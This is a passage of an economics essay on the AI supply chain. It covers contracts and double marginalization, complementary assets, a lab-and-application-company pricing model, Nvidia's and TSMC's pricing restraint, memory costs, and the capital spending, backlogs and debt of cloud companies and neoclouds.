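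Firms can also remove the double markup without a merger by signing a contract with a unit price and a fixed fee, as Kwoka and Slade (2020) point out in *Second Thoughts on Double Marginalization*. In the example, any fee between $800 and $1,200 leaves both firms better off than posted prices did. When the US Justice Department reviewed Comcast's deal for NBC Universal, it said that negotiations over discounts in cable television already removed much or all of the extra markup. Spulber (2016) extends the argument to a producer that needs several inputs from different sellers. When they bargain over supply contracts, the producer makes as much as it would if a single seller controlled all the inputs.

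Contracts do not always remove the double markup completely. Kwoka and Slade cite research on airlines that sell joint tickets, which found that some of it remained where the airlines also offered competing tickets of their own. This may be relevant to AI, where suppliers often compete with the companies they supply.

The example also assumes that every product needs exactly one unit of the input. Kwoka and Slade note that a manufacturer facing expensive steel may use some aluminum or plastic instead, which limits the damage from the steelmaker's markup. An application company can likewise send its simpler requests to a cheaper model and save the expensive one for hard cases, so the lab keeps the customer but sells it less.

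### Complementary assets and cheap complements

An invention usually needs complementary assets, such as factories, repair services or a sales force, before it earns money. Teece's *Profiting From Technological Innovation* (1986) uses these assets to explain why inventors often lose out to other firms. A later version, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, divides the assets into three kinds. Generic assets need no tailoring to the invention, like the ordinary equipment that can make most of a running shoe. With specialized assets, either the invention depends on the asset or the asset depends on the invention. With cospecialized assets, each depends on the other, as when Mazda's rotary engine needed its own repair shops, which were of little use without the engine.

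Teece's argument also depends on how easily competitors can copy the invention. If patents or secrecy protect it well, the inventor has time to build or buy the assets it lacks. If copying is easy and one firm controls a specialized asset that everyone needs, that firm could take all the profit. This is the case of the monopoly supplier and competing product makers, and the inventor is one of the makers that earn nothing.

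The British company EMI invented the CT scanner and began selling it in the United States in 1973. It lost the market lead within six years and left the business within eight. Teece argues that hospitals needed training and servicing that EMI couldn't provide, and that rivals could take the machine apart and copy it. General Electric and Technicare already had the sales and service networks. Garicano and Saa-Requejo say instead that EMI ruined itself by spending all its scanner revenue on staying ahead, and they compare this with AI labs' spending on training models. Teece's account seems stronger because it also explains why General Electric succeeded with the same product.

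Teece advises inventors to rely on contracts when their technology is well protected and the complementary assets come with "adequate capacity and a choice of sources". AI labs have a choice of sources for rented computing, and much of it is generic, since a chip's owner can rent it to different labs, but capacity is currently short. A cloud company's bargaining power over labs therefore comes more from the shortage than from anything built specially for them, and more data centers could remove that power.

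The same reasoning explains why companies try to make complements to their own products cheap. Two products are complements if customers use them together, so a lower price for one raises demand for the other. The product maker in the example earns $400 when it buys from a monopolist and $1,600 when suppliers compete. It could therefore profit from spending anything less than $1,200 to create that competition, for instance by funding a free alternative to the input. The supplier would gain $800 if the product makers began to compete.

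Garicano and Saa-Requejo propose something similar for Europe and other middle powers: a coalition of countries would fund a shared open-weight model one or two steps behind the best, so that local companies can always buy AI cheaply. Even with few customers, the model would lower the price that a leading lab can charge, but it would have to stay reasonably close in quality. If the substitute in the bargaining example cost the product maker $60 a unit instead of $30, the ceiling on the supplier's fee would rise from $375 to $1,200. Someone who co-wrote an earlier European proposal replied to the essay that Chinese open models were falling further behind the leaders.

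### A model of one lab and two application companies

*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) applies this kind of analysis to AI. In its model, one lab supplies two application companies, such as rival makers of legal assistants. The lab also sells fine-tuning, which is further training of its AI model on a company's own data.

The lab moves first and posts two prices, one for each use of the model and one for each unit of fine-tuning data. The application companies then choose how much data to use, which determines the quality of their products, and finally set their own prices. Demand for the first company's product is

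d₁ = 1 − p₁ − θp(p₁ − p₂) + q₁ + θq(q₁ − q₂)

where p is price and q is quality. The two θ terms measure how readily customers leave for a cheaper or better rival. The cost of fine-tuning rises with the square of the amount of data, both for the lab, which supplies the computing, and for the application company, which has to clean the data.

Without fine-tuning, the equations reduce to the earlier example in different units. If customers never switch over price (θp = 0), the lab earns twice as much as the application companies, just as the supplier earned $800 to the product maker's $400. In general, the application companies earn 1/(2 + θp) of what the lab earns, so their share shrinks toward zero as price competition increases.

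When application companies fine-tune a lab's model, cheaper computing can hurt them. The lab lowers its fine-tuning price, and both companies buy more to keep up with each other. Their products improve and attract more customers, and the lab may charge more for each use. Qian and colleagues show that the lab and consumers always gain. The application companies lose if computing was expensive to begin with, because they were buying so little fine-tuning that the lower price hardly helps them.

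In a numerical example, both θ terms and the data-cleaning cost equal 1, and the model has a quality of zero before fine-tuning. Cutting the lab's computing cost from 10 to 3 raises its profit by 8% and lowers each application company's by 3%. A further cut to 0.5 raises the lab's profit by 17% and each application company's by 10%.

| Change | Lab | Application companies | Consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
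| Cheaper or subsidized computing | Gains | Lose if computing is expensive, otherwise gain | Gain, before the cost of any subsidy |
| More competition on price | Loses if quality competition is strong, otherwise gains | May gain | Gain only if computing or data cleaning is expensive |
| More competition on quality | Gains | Lose | Gain |

Requiring companies to show their full prices would increase price competition, and penalizing them for exaggerating what a product can do would increase competition on quality. Surprisingly, price competition can hurt the lab and help the application companies. When the application companies' margins shrink, they spend less on fine-tuning, and the lab may cut its prices to win back their business.

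The paper's propositions are more reliable than its policy advice, which contradicts them in places. For example, Qian and colleagues prove that computing subsidies are worth their cost only when computing and data cleaning are fairly cheap, but later recommend the subsidies for when these are expensive.

The model's assumptions limit how well its results apply to the industry. It has two identical application companies, linear demand, and posted prices with no bargaining. The lab pays nothing to answer customers' requests, although real labs pay heavily for that computing. Most importantly, there is only one lab. An application company that could switch to a competing lab would resist a higher usage price, so the finding that the lab always gains from cheaper computing may not hold for labs with close rivals.

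## Judging the chip and memory suppliers

Nvidia's accounts are the best evidence that selling shovels pays in AI. In the quarter to October 25, 2026, its revenue was $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier, its gross margin was 74.8%, and its net income was $65.3 billion. Its operating profit for those three months was almost as large as Anthropic's run-rate revenue at the end of October, which was $81 billion according to 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of Nvidia's earnings call.

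Nearly all of Nvidia's profit in the October quarter came from selling equipment. Leaving out gains on shares it owns and a few smaller items lowers earnings per share only from $2.70 to $2.68. Such gains had raised its profit earlier in the year, by $15.9 billion before tax in the quarter to April, according to Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*.

Nvidia's revenue forecast of about $130 billion for the quarter to January 2027 is less impressive than it looks. The company expects a gross margin of only 71–72%. The quarter also has an extra week, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a machine-written summary of the company's filing. The table uses the midpoint of each forecast.

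| $ billion | Quarter to October 2026 | Forecast, quarter to January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 115.8 | 130.0 |
| Direct cost of sales | 29.2 | 37.1 |
| Gross profit | 86.6 | 93.0 |
| Gross margin | 74.8% | 71.5% |
| Operating profit | 77.5 | 82.0 |
| Gross profit per week | 6.7 | 6.6 |

On these figures Nvidia would sell about 4% more each week and make no more gross profit from it.

### Memory prices and Nvidia's margin

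Nvidia blames memory, the chips that hold the data its processors work on. In August, during Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Colette Kress told investors that memory prices had risen more than the company expected and would rise further. Nvidia can't pass the increase on immediately because it is hard to raise prices on orders that customers have already agreed, as the Korean journalist 박 (2026) explains in *엔비디아도 못 피한 메모리값 급등…삼성·하이닉스 협상력 강화*. The price increases that Nvidia has negotiated take effect in the fiscal year beginning on February 1, 2027, when it expects a margin of 72–73%.

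That would be only a partial recovery. Suppose Nvidia sells a system for $100 that costs $25 to supply, a margin of 75%. If more expensive memory raises the cost to $28.50, the margin falls to 71.5%. To get back to 75%, Nvidia would have to charge $114. If it raises the price by only $3.50, the margin is 72.5%, the middle of its forecast.

So Nvidia seems to be planning to recover the extra cost and little more. If memory becomes more expensive during 2027, Nvidia would have to raise its prices by about $3.64 for every extra dollar of cost to keep its margin at 72.5%. The forecasts may be cautious, since in August the company expected a margin of 74% for the October quarter and then did better.

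### How much reaches the memory makers and TSMC

*AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that memory prices rose sixfold in the year to May 2026. Even Nvidia, perhaps the world's most important memory buyer and a customer of all three major manufacturers, was paying about $8 a gigabyte for one type of module in early 2026, and the analysis says the price could exceed $13 by the end of the year. The cost of making memory is unlikely to have risen nearly as much, so most of the increase is probably profit for the manufacturers. Consumers also pay more, and Nvidia says expensive memory has held back its sales of graphics chips for home computers.

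The memory makers are gaining on Nvidia but are still far behind. Nvidia's direct costs in the October quarter were $29.2 billion, which covers everything it paid to have its equipment made, including processors from TSMC, memory and assembly. Even if all those suppliers had no costs, their combined profit on that equipment would be only a third of Nvidia's gross profit.

The forecast implies that these direct costs will rise by $7.9 billion in the next quarter. Higher sales at the old margin would account for $3.6 billion of that. The other $4.3 billion is roughly what Nvidia loses to its suppliers through the lower margin, though some of it pays for the extra memory in Nvidia's newest systems rather than for higher memory prices.

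Nishball and colleagues found that TSMC, by contrast, had kept the price of its N3 production process fairly stable, even though they expected its N3 lines to run at more than 100% of planned capacity in the second half of 2026. Nearly every important AI chip of 2026 and 2027 depends on N3. When Kress explained Nvidia's falling margin in August, she named memory and did not mention TSMC, which suggests that TSMC's prices had still not risen anywhere near as much as memory prices.

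Switching costs may explain part of the difference. One manufacturer's memory module can often replace another's, so buyers go wherever they find supply and the price follows the market. A chip designer that chooses TSMC fits its design to TSMC's process and stays for years, so TSMC risks losing a long relationship if it charges too much during a shortage. This restraint also reduces TSMC's profits in good years, when it could probably charge its largest customers more because they earn very high margins.

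### The price of an hour on a Rubin chip

Nvidia also appears to charge less than it could. Its newest system, Vera Rubin, links 72 processors in one rack and brought in almost $20 billion in its first quarter on sale. Cloud companies buy the racks and rent out the processors by the hour. In May, Nishball and colleagues estimated how low and how high that rent could go.

The floor is the lowest rent at which a cloud company would be willing to buy the system. The calculation assumes a five-year contract with 15% paid in advance and a required return of 15.6% a year, the return cloud companies were earning on Nvidia's previous generation. That gives $4.92 per processor per hour.

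The ceiling comes from rents on that previous generation. Customers were paying about $0.70 an hour for each petaflop (a quadrillion calculations per second). The estimate uses 17.5 petaflops for a Rubin processor, so renting the same speed on older chips would cost 17.5 × $0.70, or $12.25 an hour. A customer who cares only about speed should pay no more than that for Rubin.

The floor of the $4.92 to $12.25 range already includes Nvidia's profit, though the range doesn't show it separately. Suppose, as an invented example, that $4 of the $4.92 goes toward Nvidia equipment, including the cloud's return on what it spent. At a gross margin of 75%, $3 of that is Nvidia's gross profit. The remaining $1.92 covers the cost of making the equipment, along with power, buildings and staff.

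If Nvidia then raised its system price by 40%, its $4 would become $5.60 and the floor would rise to $6.52. The table shows how the three parties would divide the gains at the floor and at a rent of $8.00.

| System price and hourly rent | Nvidia's gross profit | Cloud's profit above its required return | Renter's saving compared with older chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current price, rent $4.92 | $3.00 | $0 | $7.33 |
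| Current price, rent $8.00 | $3.00 | $3.08 | $4.25 |
| 40% higher price, rent $6.52 | $4.60 | $0 | $5.73 |
| 40% higher price, rent $8.00 | $4.60 | $1.48 | $4.25 |

Nvidia gains $1.60 an hour in either case, but who pays it depends on competition among cloud providers. If they compete until they earn only their required return, rents rise by $1.60 and the renters pay. If computing power is so scarce that the rent is already $8.00, the cloud providers pay out of their extra profit.

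Nishball and colleagues calculate that a cloud charging $8.00 would earn 38% a year, apparently after a 40% price rise, though their wording is ambiguous. Either way, $8.00 is well above the higher floor, so clouds would have good reason to keep buying.

The ceiling is less reliable than the floor. It relies on advertised speeds, which few customers reach, and it assumes that the renter's only alternative is an older Nvidia chip. It also applies to one more Rubin processor rather than to millions. If Nvidia shipped enough Rubin systems to end the shortage, both rents on older chips and the ceiling would fall. Nishball and colleagues also give a more cautious figure of $9.63, still nearly twice the floor, based on how quickly the cost of computing has tended to fall.

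The same analysis says that AI labs are now "capturing all the value", which is an overstatement. Its chart shows how clouds and renters split what is left after Nvidia's profit, and Nvidia's October accounts show that this profit is large. The estimate does support the narrower conclusion that Nvidia could charge a good deal more for Rubin without losing many sales.

### Why Nvidia and TSMC hold their prices down

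Nishball and colleagues suggest three reasons for this restraint: antitrust risk, a wish to help the market grow, and fear that higher prices would push customers toward other chips.

Nvidia dominates AI processors and faces growing antitrust scrutiny, so a sharp price rise could worsen its position. If that were the main reason it holds down processor prices, Nvidia should charge more freely for products that regulators care less about. It does this with networking equipment, where a survey by Nishball and colleagues found that a neocloud may pay twice as much as a hyperscaler for the same switch. But hyperscalers have the engineers to build networks from other firms' parts, so ordinary bargaining explains the price difference just as well.

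Memory is a better test of whether fear of regulators explains Nvidia's restraint on pricing. Nishball and colleagues saw no antitrust obstacle to charging more for the memory in Rubin systems, which Nvidia can list as a separate item. They suggested a 60% margin, at which Nvidia would charge $25 for memory that costs it $10. Nvidia's forecast instead implies hardly any markup on the increase in memory costs, so fear of regulators can't be the whole explanation.

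Low prices can't immediately make the market grow during a shortage. In August, customers' forecasts implied that Nvidia's sales would double in the next fiscal year, but the company expected enough supply for growth of about 70%. Wheatley (2026), in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*, reports that Nvidia has since raised that figure to 75%. Nvidia would probably sell the same number of systems next year even if it charged more. A low price helps Nvidia later if customers spend the savings on more data centers.

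Some of Nvidia's actions fit this longer view. It has invested in AI labs because it thinks they need more money to grow, and charging them less also leaves them with more money. According to 东方财富网, Nvidia told investors in November that all customers pay the same prices and that it allocates scarce systems mainly to those with sites and funding ready. This gets systems into use quickly, though an auction would have raised more money immediately.

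The threat from other chips is also weak in the short run, because Google's and Amazon's chips need the same scarce production capacity. It matters more for purchases several years ahead. A company deciding whether to design a chip must guess what Nvidia will charge when that chip is ready, and a 40% price increase now would make the project look much more attractive. In November Nvidia did not rule out adjusting its prices as competition changes.

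This explanation is more convincing for hyperscalers, which can design chips, than for neoclouds, which mostly can't. Nvidia could charge neoclouds more for processors but doesn't. It may fear that regulators would object to unequal prices, or it may want neoclouds to grow into an alternative to the hyperscalers. I doubt outside observers could distinguish the two motives from price data alone.

TSMC's position is different because its customers have few alternatives for advanced chips. Nishball and colleagues think it is limiting its price increases to avoid a backlash and to keep customers loyal, which would protect its profits in future downturns. They add that Nvidia would happily pay TSMC more, because Nvidia's smaller rivals would struggle to pay the same. TSMC may therefore have another reason to limit prices, since driving out those rivals would leave it more dependent on Nvidia.

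Nvidia has negotiated price increases since May, but they are much smaller than the 40% that Nishball and colleagues thought the market would accept. If the system that costs $28.50 to supply sold for $140 instead of $100, the gross margin would be about 80%, but Nvidia forecasts 72–73% for the coming year. Rents on older chips have meanwhile risen, so the gap between what Nvidia charges and what buyers would pay has probably not closed.

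Nvidia is also increasing what it earns from each data center by selling more of the equipment inside. Kress put its potential revenue per gigawatt of data center capacity at $25 billion for the previous generation and $40 billion for Vera Rubin. Nishball and colleagues found that the total cost per watt was almost the same for the two, at $37.40 and $38.10. These figures don't fit well with Nvidia's, and the two sets may be based on different definitions of a watt of capacity. But Nvidia's figure includes additional products, such as its own general-purpose processors, several kinds of networking and a chip designed for very fast responses, so some of the increase comes from sales that other suppliers might have made.

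### Customers that design their own chips

Google and Amazon buy Nvidia's processors but also design their own, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, to avoid paying Nvidia's markup. Hyperscalers paid Nvidia $60.1 billion in the October quarter. At its average margin, $45 billion of this was gross profit. Nvidia's total operating expenses, including research, sales and administration, were $9.2 billion. A hyperscaler that replaced a tenth of these purchases could save up to $4.5 billion a quarter, before the costs of chip design and any design partner.

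A company that used Google's chips instead of Nvidia's would still pay the markups of TSMC and the memory makers. TSMC probably manufactured the chips in either case, and one of the three big memory companies probably supplied the memory. In this respect, these suppliers fit the gold-rush analogy better than Nvidia does, because they earn money whichever chip designer wins.

Nvidia's sales provide mixed evidence on how much business it is losing to its customers' in-house chips. Its revenue from AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises, few of which design chips, rose 195% in a year. Subtracting that revenue from the data center total implies that sales to hyperscalers rose about 70%. This gap would be expected if in-house chips were replacing some Nvidia purchases. However, hyperscalers also rent Nvidia chips from neoclouds, so some of their demand is counted in the other group.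 In the latest quarter, as Rubin systems arrived, sales to hyperscalers also grew faster than sales to the other group, by 23% against 18%.

For now, Amazon seems to be using its own chips more to supplement Nvidia's than to replace them. In August its cloud division agreed to deploy another two million Nvidia processors by mid-2028. The deal is weak evidence of which chips Amazon prefers, because during a shortage a company that can sell all the computing power it can find will buy from every supplier.

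When an analyst asked about OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, Huang replied that many such chips handle only inference, the work of running a finished model, and serve a single cloud or service. Nvidia's chips can both train and run models, and they work in any cloud. That makes them easier to rent to someone else if the original customer leaves, which matters much more to a lender or a neocloud than to Google or OpenAI, which can keep specialized chips in use with their own models.

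Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, argues that Nvidia's advantage has always come more from the software, systems and supply chain around the chip than from the chip itself. The start of Rubin production supports this to some extent, since hyperscalers put the new system into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation took. A rival would have to match that whole process as well as the processor's speed.

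Nvidia's supply chain may be its hardest advantage to copy at present, because the company has reserved so much of TSMC's output and the available memory. That advantage will shrink as factories expand, while customers' chip designs keep improving. The hyperscalers therefore seem more likely to limit Nvidia's prices in a few years than in 2027.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Nvidia is also moving closer to the users of AI. In September 2026 it signed an agreement to buy Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models for developers to download. According to 东方财富网, Hugging Face serves more than 18 million developers and 200,000 companies. Nvidia also trains its own open models, called Nemotron.

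Open models and chips are complements, since a cheaper model leaves customers with more to spend on the computing that runs it. Huang estimated in August that nearly all open models run on Nvidia's hardware. The companies behind the largest closed models are designing their own chips, so a customer who chooses an open model is less likely to end up on a competitor's hardware. That advantage may be worth more to Nvidia than anything it could earn by charging Hugging Face's users.

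The purchase weakens one assumption behind the shovel-seller analogy, that suppliers don't compete with their customers. OpenAI and Anthropic buy computing that runs on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia will own a leading distributor of free alternatives to their models. Huang answered that Nvidia benefits whenever any model succeeds, open or closed. That holds as long as the total amount of computing grows. If cheap open models reduced the labs' income enough to make them cut back on training, Nvidia would lose some chip sales too.

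### The risk in $390 billion of supply commitments

By the common measure of capital spending, Nvidia takes very little risk with its own money. It spent $2.7 billion on property, equipment and intangible assets in the quarter to July 2026, less than 3% of its revenue. TSMC and the memory makers own the factories, and cloud companies own most of the data centers.

However, Nvidia has contracted to buy components and production capacity years in advance, and these commitments grew from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. Memory accounts for much of the increase, though 박 notes that the total also covers other components. Including what it has promised to customers, Nvidia's commitments total $540 billion, according to Shilov (2026) in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

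Of the $279 billion in commitments outstanding in July, $267 billion fell due by January 2029. The commitments look manageable if Nvidia's forecasts are right. Revenue growth of 75% would bring sales to about $740 billion in the next fiscal year, with direct costs of around $200 billion. At that rate, Nvidia would use up $390 billion of supplies in a little under two years. If sales stayed flat, the same supplies would last more than three years. Nvidia plans a new generation of chips every year, and components reserved for one design may not suit the next.

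If demand falls short of expectations, and Nvidia can't use a third of what it has ordered and recovers only half the cost of that third, it would lose $65 billion. That is less than its operating profit in the October quarter, so the commitments alone would be unlikely to threaten its survival. But the loss would come when profits were already falling, and if the contracts fix today's memory prices, Nvidia would still be paying them after the market price had dropped.

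Something like this has already happened on a small scale. In the quarter to April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unwanted stock and purchase obligations after US export rules cut off the market for H20, a chip it had designed for China. The charge cut its gross margin for the quarter from about 71% to about 61%. Nvidia recovered within months because demand elsewhere was strong, but it would not have that support if demand fell worldwide.

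Nvidia's average time to collect payment also rose from 45 days to 60 between April and July, because it gave some large customers with strong credit more time to pay. Taxes and a larger stock of components used up cash as well. Nvidia reported net income of $59.7 billion for the July quarter, but its free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and buying equipment, was $21.3 billion.

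Long-term contracts move risk from the memory makers to Nvidia. In earlier booms, memory companies built factories when prices were high and then had to sell the output during a glut. A buyer committed for several years protects them from part of this risk. They remain exposed to customers without such contracts, and Nvidia could ask for new terms if its own sales fall.

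## Judging the cloud companies

Cloud companies buy the shovels and rent them out. They need years of rent to recover the purchase price, so they carry the capital risk that a supplier avoids in the analogy.

In the third quarter of 2026, the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google took in $109.9 billion. The parent companies' capital spending that quarter was $172.5 billion, though part of it went to their other businesses.

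### Third-quarter results

| Quarter to September 2026 | Amazon (AWS) | Microsoft (Azure) | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud revenue, $ billion | 46.0 | 33.2 | 30.7 |
| Growth in a year | 39% | 48% | 103% |
| Cloud operating income, $ billion | 17.8 | Not separate | 11.1 |
| Operating margin | 38.6% | Not separate | 36.2% |
| Whole company's capital spending, $ billion | 75.9 | 45.2 | 51.4 |
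| Backlog, $ billion | 578 | 677 | 568 |

These margins are good and rising. The dollar amounts in Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026) imply that the operating margin of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, was about 35% a year earlier. Google Cloud's was about 24%, going by the figures in Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Microsoft includes Azure in its Agents and Infra segment along with its Microsoft 365 office software, so Azure's profit is unknown.

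Scarcity probably explains much of this. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that demand still exceeds supply (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says customers take new capacity almost as fast as the company installs it. The margins may therefore fall when supply catches up.

None of the three results shows how much of the revenue comes from AI. Amazon (2026) reports that Fortune 500 companies spent nearly seven times as much on Bedrock, its service for running AI models, as they did a year earlier, but it doesn't give the dollar amount. Microsoft's most useful figure is the $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in its quarterly filing. Google says that sales of complete systems built on its TPU chips were "a meaningful contributor" to growth (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103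 Percent*).

Google's statement complicates the comparison with its rivals, because a company records revenue from a sale much sooner than revenue from rent. If, to use an invented figure, $5 billion of Google Cloud's quarterly revenue came from selling systems, and it sold none a year earlier, the rest of the business grew about 70%, compared with 103% for the whole. Selling systems also moves the capital risk to the buyer, which puts Google in Nvidia's position for that part of its sales. Amazon plans to follow by selling its Trainium chips outside AWS by the end of 2027, according to *现金流"烧穿了"！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of its earnings call.

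Capital spending is just as hard to divide. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion in 2026, but that includes robots and satellites, as D'Innocenzio (2026) notes in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. Microsoft's capital spending of $45.2 billion includes assets it has leased or not yet paid for, and its cash spending was $39.4 billion, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布"炸裂"业绩* (2026). All three companies also run their own products in some of the data centers that serve their cloud customers.

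### How capital spending reaches the margin

A cloud company's operating margin includes depreciation only on equipment already in use. When spending is growing this quickly, the margin therefore reflects a smaller and older set of data centers than the one the company is paying for.

Suppose Amazon spends $60 billion a quarter on AWS buildings and equipment that last eight years on average, and that power, staff and other costs equal 20% of any new revenue. After a year it has added $240 billion of assets, which raise depreciation by $7.5 billion a quarter if we ignore old equipment that Amazon finishes writing off.

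If AWS grows 40% in that year, its quarterly revenue rises by $18.4 billion. That covers the depreciation and other new costs with $7.2 billion left over, and the operating margin stays at about 39%. If AWS grows only 20%, revenue rises by $9.2 billion, slightly less than the new costs, and the margin falls to about 32%. AWS would still be very profitable, but it would earn slightly less than it did before spending the $240 billion.

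Jassy expects AWS to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which is close to the rate Amazon would need in this example. About three quarters of Microsoft's capital spending went to short-lived assets such as chips, which it depreciates faster than buildings.

The spending reduces free cash flow much sooner. Amazon's operations generated $168.3 billion in the twelve months to September, but its free cash flow was minus $42.4 billion. Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter alone (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Alphabet sold $84.8 billion of shares in June to help pay for the build-out, and expects its capital spending to rise from $200 billion in 2026 to $300 billion in 2027. Microsoft expects its free cash flow to stay positive in the fiscal year to June 2027.

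Alphabet has also made promises that its capital spending doesn't include. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, lists $924.4 billion of purchase commitments from Alphabet's quarterly filing, including chips, servers, electricity and video rights. Another $98.5 billion is in guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment. Some of these guarantees require Alphabet to pay if a tenant doesn't.

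### Backlog and its largest customers

Cloud companies answer worries about their spending by pointing to their backlog, which is future revenue already under contract. Amazon's $578 billion is about three years of AWS revenue at the current rate, and Alphabet's $568 billion is more than four and a half years of Google Cloud's. Microsoft's $677 billion covers all its commercial contracts, including office software, so it equals a little over two and a half years of revenue from Microsoft's cloud products as a whole, which earn $63.9 billion a quarter.

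The companies' earnings releases don't divide the backlog by customer, but a rough estimate is possible for Microsoft. dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026), an AI-assisted German report on the results, says that OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft has recorded about $34 billion of revenue from OpenAI since July 2025. Even if all of that came out of the new commitment, $216 billion would remain, or 32% of the backlog, unless the companies have since changed the agreement. Anthropic has committed to pay Microsoft at least $44.9 billion through May 2033, whether or not it uses the computing. Together, the two labs account for nearly two fifths of the backlog.

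Alphabet's backlog includes a $16.8 billion contract, only 3% of the total, with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google holds a minority stake.

Oracle, a smaller cloud company, has been the most exposed to a single lab. In the quarter to November 2025, its cloud infrastructure revenue rose 68% from a year earlier to $4.1 billion, while its capital spending was about $12 billion. Its backlog had reached $523 billion. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over about five years. That contract would make up more than half the backlog, and OpenAI would have to pay Oracle an average of about $60 billion a year, several times the annual revenue of Oracle's whole infrastructure business at the time.

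OpenAI also matters a great deal to Microsoft's current sales. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the $10 billion from OpenAI was about 11% of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter, more than Microsoft made from Xbox or from search and advertising. In the previous fiscal year, OpenAI brought in an average of $6 billion a quarter. If the amount rose steadily through that year, the first quarter was below the average, so OpenAI's quarterly contribution has grown by more than $4 billion in a year. Azure's revenue grew by $10.8 billion, so OpenAI may account for well over a third of that growth. However, some of OpenAI's payments are a share of its sales rather than rent, and Microsoft may record those elsewhere.

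Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, reports on an analysis that attributes about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI. Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI was $24.1 billion in the fiscal year to June, so its total AI revenue would be around $34 billion.

A large customer weakens its supplier even if it always pays. Suppose a cloud company has 100 chips and rents each for $10 a day. Running a chip costs $3 a day and depreciation is $5, so the full cost is $8. If a customer renting one chip asks for a discount, the company can refuse and rent the chip to someone else for about $10.

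Suppose one customer rents 40 of the 100 chips. If it leaves, the cloud can attract enough new renters at once to fill the chips only by cutting its price to $8 for everyone, which lowers its revenue from $1,000 a day to $800. It would also earn $800 by charging the large customer $5 and keeping the other 60 chips at $10, so it is better off accepting any price above $5 than losing that customer. The large customer can therefore push its price well below the full cost, because the cloud can't undo its purchase of the chips.

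A long contract postpones this bargaining until renewal, provided the customer can pay. If the customer can't, the cloud company loses the income and has to find another use for the chips after the customer's failure has probably reduced rents. It may also lose money the customer already owes. At the end of September, OpenAI owed Microsoft $7.2 billion, or about 66 days of payments at its third-quarter rate.

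Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a similar point about his competitors. He told analysts that selling a lot of capacity to "like four customers" can produce a few quarters of growth but isn't a business (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). He wants many ordinary companies as customers instead, and will take very large orders only at the right price. Microsoft's own heavy dependence on OpenAI makes his remark less persuasive. But he has good reason to prefer ordinary business customers, because they are slower to leave than AI labs.

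### How a neocloud's operating profit becomes a loss

The hyperscalers can pay for much of their construction from advertising, retail and software profits. A neocloud usually has to borrow, and it must pay interest to its lenders before its shareholders get anything.

The hypothetical neocloud from earlier bought $200 million of chips and makes an operating profit of $15 million a year on revenue of $100 million. If it borrowed $160 million of the purchase price at 10%, it pays $16 million in interest in the first year and loses $1 million before tax, even though its operating margin is still 15%. If rents fall 10%, operating profit drops to $5 million and the loss grows to $11 million.

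If the company stops expanding and repays $40 million at the end of the first year, its interest falls to $12 million and it makes a profit of $3 million in the second year. But neoclouds are expanding quickly. If the company also buys a second $200 million of chips on the same terms, and they take six months to start earning, it pays $28 million of interest in the second year on an operating profit of only $22.5 million. Its loss widens to $5.5 million even though every chip earns what the company expected.

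CoreWeave showed this pattern on a much larger scale in the third quarter of 2025. It reported revenue of $1.36 billion and operating income of $52 million, a margin of about 4%. Its interest expense was $311 million, or 23% of revenue. Other items reduced the net loss to $110 million.

Construction delays hurt borrowers in particular, because interest accrues while a building is unfinished. Microsoft spent less than it had forecast in the third quarter of 2026, partly because other companies delivered capacity late. Microsoft lost some sales as a result, but a similar delay can determine whether a heavily indebted supplier makes a profit that year.

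### What rental prices do to a chip already bought

Rents for the same chip model have changed a lot over time. Nvidia's H100, which many labs used in the first years of the boom, rented for about $3.05 an hour on a one-year contract at launch. The price fell to about $1.70 by mid-2025 and recovered to about $2.40 in 2026.

The owner's costs barely change with the rent, so most of any change in rent becomes a change in profit. Suppose a cloud company paid $36,000 for each H100, including the chip's share of the server and network. It expects the chip to last five years, rents it out 90% of the time, and spends $5,000 a year per chip on power, space and staff.

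| Rent per hour | Revenue in a year | Left after running costs | Operating profit after depreciation | Return on the purchase price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3.05 | $24,000 | $19,000 | $11,800 | 33% |
| $1.70 | $13,400 | $8,400 | $1,200 | 3% |
| $2.40 | $18,900 | $13,900 | $6,700 | 19% |

The 44% fall in rent cuts profit by about 90%, and the later 41% rise more than quintuples it. At $1.70 an hour, an owner who had borrowed most of the purchase price at 10% would have lost money on every chip but still kept it running, because the rent was well above the running costs. Low rents therefore take little supply off the market until the chips are old.

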